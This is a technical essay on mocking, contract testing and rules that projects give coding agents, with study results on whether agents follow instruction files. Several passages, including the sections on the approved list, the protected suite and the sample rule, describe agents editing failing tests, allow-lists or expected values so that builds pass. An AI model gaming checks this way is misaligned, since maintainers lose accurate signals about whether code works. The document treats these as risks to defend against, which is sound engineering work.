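To find false stubs, a tool would have to report the first disagreement instead of repairing it. It could do this without a language model by calling the real method with the stub's arguments and comparing the results. A person would then have to review the reported disagreements, because some stubs are deliberately unusual, such as one that simulates a full disk. Many stubs also return something the real method never could. In Lee and colleagues' example, a developer's stub returns a mock in place of a page of log entries. MockMill's test creates another such mock and expects the real class to return it, although the class has no access to that mock.

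### Evidence from people and from agents

There appears to be no published study of whether contract tests catch more integration faults in code written by agents. The argument for using them is based on how they work, as in the payment example, and on the experience of human teams.

Reported experience with contract testing is favourable but mostly anecdotal. *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019), from the British government's payment service, reports confidence that each newly released service will work with the others, but also a more complicated build process. Microsoft (2025) reports that Pact's support varies by programming language, and that the Java version is much more mature than the Python one. Neither source compares the number of faults before and after adopting contract testing.

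Contract-testing tools for coding agents already exist. *Codex CLI for Contract Testing* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent can write contracts, start verification and check with the broker whether a release is safe. *Codex CLI for API Contract Testing* (2026) lists specialised agents that generate and review Pact tests, and repeats PactFlow's claim that such tools make writing and maintaining the tests up to 60% faster. That figure comes from the seller and measures speed, which is no advantage if nobody verifies the contracts.

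The closest experiment uses "contract" in a different sense, to mean the conditions that should hold before and after a function runs. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent wrote down these conditions before it wrote tests. When its list included the condition that a bug violated, the tests found the bug in 54.9% of cases, compared with 19.4% when the condition was missing. Some of this gap may be because obvious conditions are easier both to write down and to test. The result fits the payment example, in which the written contract helps only if it contains the correct rule.

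Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, tested a tool that records an application's real inputs and outputs in a contract before an agent rebuilds the application. The direct test of the contract covers only one application and one run, so it is weak evidence of how well the idea works in general. More useful is a later correction to the report, which describes a script meant to stop the agent from breaking one of the tool's rules. The script crashed every time it ran, and the crash did not stop the agent, so no released version of the tool enforced the rule until a fix in September 2026. A release check can fail in the same way if the deployment script ignores the broker's error code. The shop can test for this by publishing a contract that expects "ok" from a test copy of the payment service and then trying to release that copy.

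## Which rules limit what may be mocked, and do agents follow them?

Most published rules allow test doubles at the edge of a program and discourage them inside it, although one influential school of testing does use them inside. Coding agents often follow the rules in their instruction files, but not reliably, so a project that depends on a rule about mocking has to check automatically that agents follow it.

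### Mock only what you own

In *Mock Roles, not Objects* (Freeman, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2004), the programmers who developed mock objects present them as a way to design a program, not mainly as replacements for outside services. They find mocks less interesting for isolating tests from third-party libraries than many programmers think.

In this method, the programmer tests checkout before any payment code exists. The test needs something that can take a payment, so the programmer decides which calls checkout will make to it and writes a mock for that role. The mock's expected calls then serve as the specification for the next class. According to *mocks are not about isolation but about responsibilities* (2009), a report of a talk by Freeman, his reason is that an interface lists the methods a program can call, but not when and how to call them.

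In the same talk, Freeman advised programmers to "only mock what you own". *TDD* (2009), a blog post on this rule, illustrates it with Hibernate, a Java library that connects programs to databases. Programmers often mock Hibernate's `EntityManager` and check that their code called certain methods on it. But they do not know which calls are correct, so the test only records their guess. A coding agent that mocks a payment company's client library without reading the documentation has the same problem.

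The Google Testing Blog recommends a way around this for libraries that have no usable real or fake version. The programmer writes a small class that calls the library, known as a wrapper, and mocks the wrapper:

```python
class Payments:
    def __init__(self, client):
        self.client = client

    def charge(self, euros):
        reply = self.client.create_charge(amount=round(euros * 100), currency="eur")
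        return reply.status == "succeeded"
```

A checkout test can now replace `Payments` with a double that returns true or false. The double no longer has to include the company's status word or unit of money, because only the wrapper contains those details.

A commenter on the blog post asks how to unit test the wrapper itself. Mocking the company's client there would bring back the guess, so it is better to run the wrapper against the company's sandbox account. If an agent had written `amount=euros`, every checkout test would still pass and only the sandbox test would fail. With the wrapper, only a few lines of code still need to be tested against a real service.

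### The classical and mockist schools

Martin Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) describes two schools of testing. Classical testers use real objects where they can and a test double where the real object is awkward to use. Mockists use a mock for any object with interesting behaviour. In Fowler's example, an order takes goods from a warehouse and sends an email if there are too few. A classical tester would use a real warehouse object and a double for the email service, while a mockist would mock both.

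Mockists point out that when other classes' tests mock the warehouse, a fault in it usually makes only its own tests fail. With real objects, the tests of every class that uses the warehouse can fail too, and someone has to find the cause. Classical testers reply that the cause is normally the last edit. This reasoning applies well to coding agents, which often run the tests after each edit.

Fowler's main concern about mockist tests is that they depend on the code's implementation. In his example, if a programmer changes how an order object calls a warehouse object, the mock assertions fail even when the result is the same. He also warns that tests with wrong expectations can pass and hide errors. He prefers the classical style but admits that he has tried the mockist style only on toy programs, and he wants whole-system tests alongside either style.

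Google reached a similar preference through experience. Trenk and Bly write that mocking frameworks were very popular there at first because they made tests easy to write. After several years, engineers found that these tests needed constant maintenance and rarely caught bugs. Trenk and Bly now recommend real implementations first, fakes second, and stubs and mock assertions when neither is practical. They say practice still varies widely between teams. Their account covers a very large number of tests, but it is one company's experience and not a measured comparison.

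The positions differ most on the shop's own classes. `DeliveryPrices` in the table is a class that calculates postage.

| | Freeman and Pryce | Fowler | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Mock an interface that the shop defines for its orders, not the database library | A real database if it is easy to use, otherwise a double | A real database if it is fast and predictable, otherwise a fake |
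| Payment service | Mock the shop's own `Payments` class | Any kind of double | A fake, ideally from the payment company |
| `DeliveryPrices` | Mock it in the tests of checkout | Use the real object | Use the real object |

As in the earlier example, a mock of `DeliveryPrices` can return 5 when the real class returns 500 cents, and only a test that uses the real object exposes the mistake. The argument for mocks as a design tool is also weaker for agents, because an agent can write the real class in the same task and use it straight away.

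Other writers limit mocks to the boundary. Osherove does so because mocks inside a program make its design harder to change, and he calls this almost the exact opposite of Freeman and Pryce's advice. *Styles of unit testing* accepts mocks for a changeable dependency that the programmer does not control, which seems to directly contradict "only mock what you own". In the shop, though, both rules allow a double for `Payments`, because the shop owns it and it is at the boundary.

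### What projects tell their agents

In October 2025, Hora and Robbes searched GitHub for instruction files that mention mocks, as they report in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*

| File | Number found | Mention "test" | Mention "mock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 112,000 | 102,000 | 13,000 (12%) |
| copilot-instructions.md | 44,000 | 27,000 | 7,000 (16%) |
| CURSOR.md | 4,800 | 1,300 | 200 (4%) |

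The number of files with a rule about mocking is probably lower, because the search also counts files that merely list a folder called `mocks`. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a smaller study by Ardic and colleagues, in which 249 of 300 repositories told agents how to run the tests, but advice on mocking was much less common.

Instruction files contain many other rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions, which had a median length of 818 words. Most repositories had rules about testing.

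Hora and Robbes quote three projects whose rules on mocking have little in common:

- browser-use, a tool with which AI agents control a web browser, has the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" Its only exception is the language model.
- Home Assistant tells agents to "Mock external APIs" and to use realistic data for the replies.
- Apache Superset, a program for data charts, specifies which mock class to use: `MagicMock` for configuration objects, and not `AsyncMock` for synchronous code, which finishes each step before it starts the next.

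The first two rules concern what an agent may replace. Superset's prevents a technical mistake but leaves the agent free to replace anything.

### Do agents follow the rules?

There is very little direct evidence on whether agents follow rules about mocking. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits in browser-use that added doubles. Three involved the language model, which the rule allows, and two seemed to fall outside that exception. The five don't include commits in which an agent obeyed the rule by adding no double, so 40% is not a failure rate. Hora and Robbes also don't compare browser-use before and after it adopted the rule.

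Voria and colleagues measured compliance with many kinds of rules. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made under them in 268 repositories. One language model picked out the instructions whose effect should be visible in the changed files, and another wrote scripts to check them, such as one that tests whether new method names have the required format.

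Where the scripts could measure compliance, agents followed the instructions more often than not. But the results were sharply split, with agents following some instructions consistently and others essentially never. Part of this split may come from the method. An instruction that applies to only one commit can score only 0% or 100%, and a faulty script that rejects everything makes it look as if agents never obey. The researchers also set a low standard for the scripts, accepting any that judged at least two of ten invented examples correctly and largely agreed with another script.

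An experiment avoids some of these problems because every agent receives the same rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one line to the instruction files of 86 tasks from ten repositories, telling the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and ran each version three times. A run counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

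| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order: "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Condition: "If you add or modify…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify… without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in a different agent program, qwen-code, so the low figures on the right may come from the models, the program or both. Agents using three of the four models followed the condition significantly less often than either kind of order. The researchers suggest this is because an agent first has to notice that the condition applies.

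The figures for the prohibition may not apply to a ban on mocks, because "Never change a function without the comment" requires the agent to add something, while "never mock the basket" requires it to leave something out. Each wording was also tested with only one sentence, so the differences may come from those particular sentences.

Moving a rule or shortening the file that contains it may not help much. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a similarly simple rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. He varied the configuration file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, whether the file was split into several, and whether a contradictory instruction was present. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, none of the four changed compliance. Compliance did vary with the coding task and with how many functions the agent had already written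 in the session.

A rule about mocking is harder to follow than a rule about comments, because it can interfere with the task. If an agent has no database and may not use a double, it has to leave the test unwritten and report that. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which none of four models ever followed project rules that required them to refuse a contribution.

An instruction such as "Use `FakeOrders` from `tests/fakes.py`" may work better than "avoid unnecessary mocks" because it names the preferred tool. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than unnamed tools.

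### An approved list of boundaries

A machine can enforce a rule only if it can inspect what the rule refers to. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow repositories' policies, includes only mandatory rules that name an artifact a checker can open. A list of permitted test doubles would qualify, unlike an instruction to "mock sensibly".

In the shop, the list might contain `Payments`, `Mailer` and `Clock`. A script searches the tests for every double and stops the build if a test replaces anything else, such as `DeliveryPrices`. Google does the reverse for Java. The owner of a class can mark it `@DoNotMock`, and a programmer who tries to mock it gets an error.

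When a test passes a plain `MagicMock()` to the code, the script cannot tell what the mock replaces, so the project should require `create_autospec`, which names the class. The script can still miss a double that the agent writes by hand, such as a class called `SimpleDelivery`. It also accepts any double of `Payments`, however inaccurate.

False alarms arise when a test has a good reason to replace something unusual. For example, a programmer may replace Python's own function for opening files to simulate a full disk. The team can add such cases to the list, but a person should approve each addition, because an agent could otherwise add `DeliveryPrices` to make the build pass.

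### A scan for tests that replace what they test

A second script can look for a test that replaces a function and then calls it directly. This would catch the earlier test of `basket_total`.

A simple version of this scan produces many false alarms in Python. A test of checkout that needs a double of `Payments` should call `patch("shop.checkout.Payments")`, because `patch` has to replace the name in the module that uses it. A scan that looks only at this path will report that the test has replaced part of checkout. To avoid this error, the scan has to follow the import and find that `Payments` comes from another file.

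The scan misses tests that replace everything around the function, such as the sorting test whose doubles could not sort. It can also miss a replacement in a shared setup file. A coverage tool that records which lines each test ran can detect such a replacement, because the real function's lines never run during its own test. Someone still has to specify which function each test is for, usually through a naming convention.

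### An integration suite that the agent cannot edit

The third measure is a set of integration tests that every change must pass and only people can edit. The build takes these tests from the main branch or a separate repository, ignores the agent's copy, and runs them against the real database and the payment sandbox.

Protected tests catch the wrong amount and status word because they are not based on the agent's assumptions. The agent also cannot edit a failing test to make it pass. But the suite checks only the behavior someone has written tests for. If an agent adds refunds and no protected test makes a refund, the build passes whether or not refunds work.

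Pytest's `conftest.py` files and the build settings need the same protection as the test files. Pytest loads `conftest.py` from the folders above a test, and code in that file can replace `Payments` for every test below it. A change to the build settings can skip the whole suite.

The suite raises a false alarm whenever the shop changes its behaviour on purpose, because the old expectation fails until a person updates it. It also raises false alarms when the sandbox fails, and using the sandbox adds delays, as any real service does.

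### Breaking the code on purpose

The last check makes something fail deliberately and requires the tests to notice. It is a small form of mutation testing that covers only the functions in the current change:

```python
for function in changed_functions():
    with replaced_by_constant(function):
        assert some_test_fails(), function
```

The script replaces each changed function with one that returns a fixed value, such as 0 or false, and runs the tests. If all the tests pass, they don't depend on what the function does. The script would have caught GPT-5.4's test for the document manager, because that test still passed after researchers replaced the function with `return 0`. A fixed value is better than an error because an error makes a test fail even if the test never checks the function's result.

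Like other mutation testing, the check does not detect a wrong double, such as the one that returns "ok". It raises a false alarm if the correct result equals the fixed value, or if the function only writes a message for programmers that no test needs to check. It takes longer for larger changes. With ten changed functions and tests that take 30 seconds, it adds five minutes.

A related script disconnects a service and requires the integration tests to fail. It catches end-to-end tests that have silently switched to a fake, because the fake keeps working without a connection. It also raises false alarms for code that should survive an outage. If the shop charges standard postage when the carrier's price service is down, a test that expects standard postage may pass with or without the service. A failure shows only that the test needs the service, and the test may still check nothing useful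 when the service is connected.

Applied to faults from the shop, the checks overlap very little:

| Fault | Approved list | Scan | Protected suite | Broken function | Disconnected service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test replaces `basket_total` and then calls it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The payment double accepts 25.00 and returns "ok" | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The "Refund" button leads nowhere | No | No | If it includes a refund | No | No |
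| An end-to-end test uses a fake without anyone noticing | No | No | If it reads the company's records | No | Yes |

A team that can adopt only one of these should choose the protected suite, because only it detects a misunderstanding of the payment service. Every team should give each check it adopts a deliberately bad test and confirm that the build stops.

### A total ban or a boundary rule?

A total ban on mocking, like the one in browser-use, is short and leaves the agent little to decide. A script can enforce much of the ban by searching for mocking libraries. The ban works best where the real dependencies run on the programmer's computer, as a web browser does.

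Under a strict ban, the shop would lose its tests for rare errors. For example, it could not check that its code stops after the second payment attempt, because that test needs a stub that times out once and then approves the payment. The ban would also remove any test that needs the clock to show midnight.

Some of these tests are still possible if the ban covers only mocking libraries. The real payment client could connect to a small local program that ignores the first request and answers the second. Writing this program takes more work than stubbing the client, and the programmer still has to know the format of the company's replies.

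A ban also fits badly with agents that work offline, which would have to leave the payment code untested or break the rule.

A boundary rule lets tests replace listed dependencies with test doubles, but someone has to maintain the list, and the permitted doubles can still be wrong. For a program that relies on paid outside services, such a rule is usually better than a ban on mocks, provided that integration tests check the same boundaries. The two approaches overlap. The ban in browser-use exempts the language model, which is slow, costly and unpredictable, so it is in effect a boundary rule with one entry.

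### A sample rule

A project like the shop could put these lines in its instruction file:

```text
1. Use real objects in tests for every class not listed in tests/boundaries.txt.
2. Create each double with create_autospec.
3. Cite the recording or documentation page behind every outside reply or error that a double imitates.
4. Check results, and count calls only when they change something outside the shop.
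5. Run `make integration` before finishing, and copy its last line into your summary.
6. Leave tests/boundaries.txt and tests/integration/ unchanged, and ask a person to correct mistakes in them.
```

Each line is a direct order, the wording that the two Claude models followed most often, and most lines name a file, a function or a command that a script can look for. None of them depends on the agent's obedience alone:

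| Line | Failure it prevents | How the project checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mock of `DeliveryPrices` hides a mix-up of euros and cents | The script for the approved list |
| 2 | A test passes with the misspelt method `create_chrage` | The same script |
| 3 | The double returns "ok" where the company sends "succeeded" | A script looks for the citation, and a reviewer reads the cited page |
| 4 | The code asks the bank again for a payment it has already authorised | A reviewer |
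| 5 | A finished refund handler has no working button | The build runs the protected suite again |
| 6 | The agent changes the expected status to match its own code | The repository requires a person's approval for these files |
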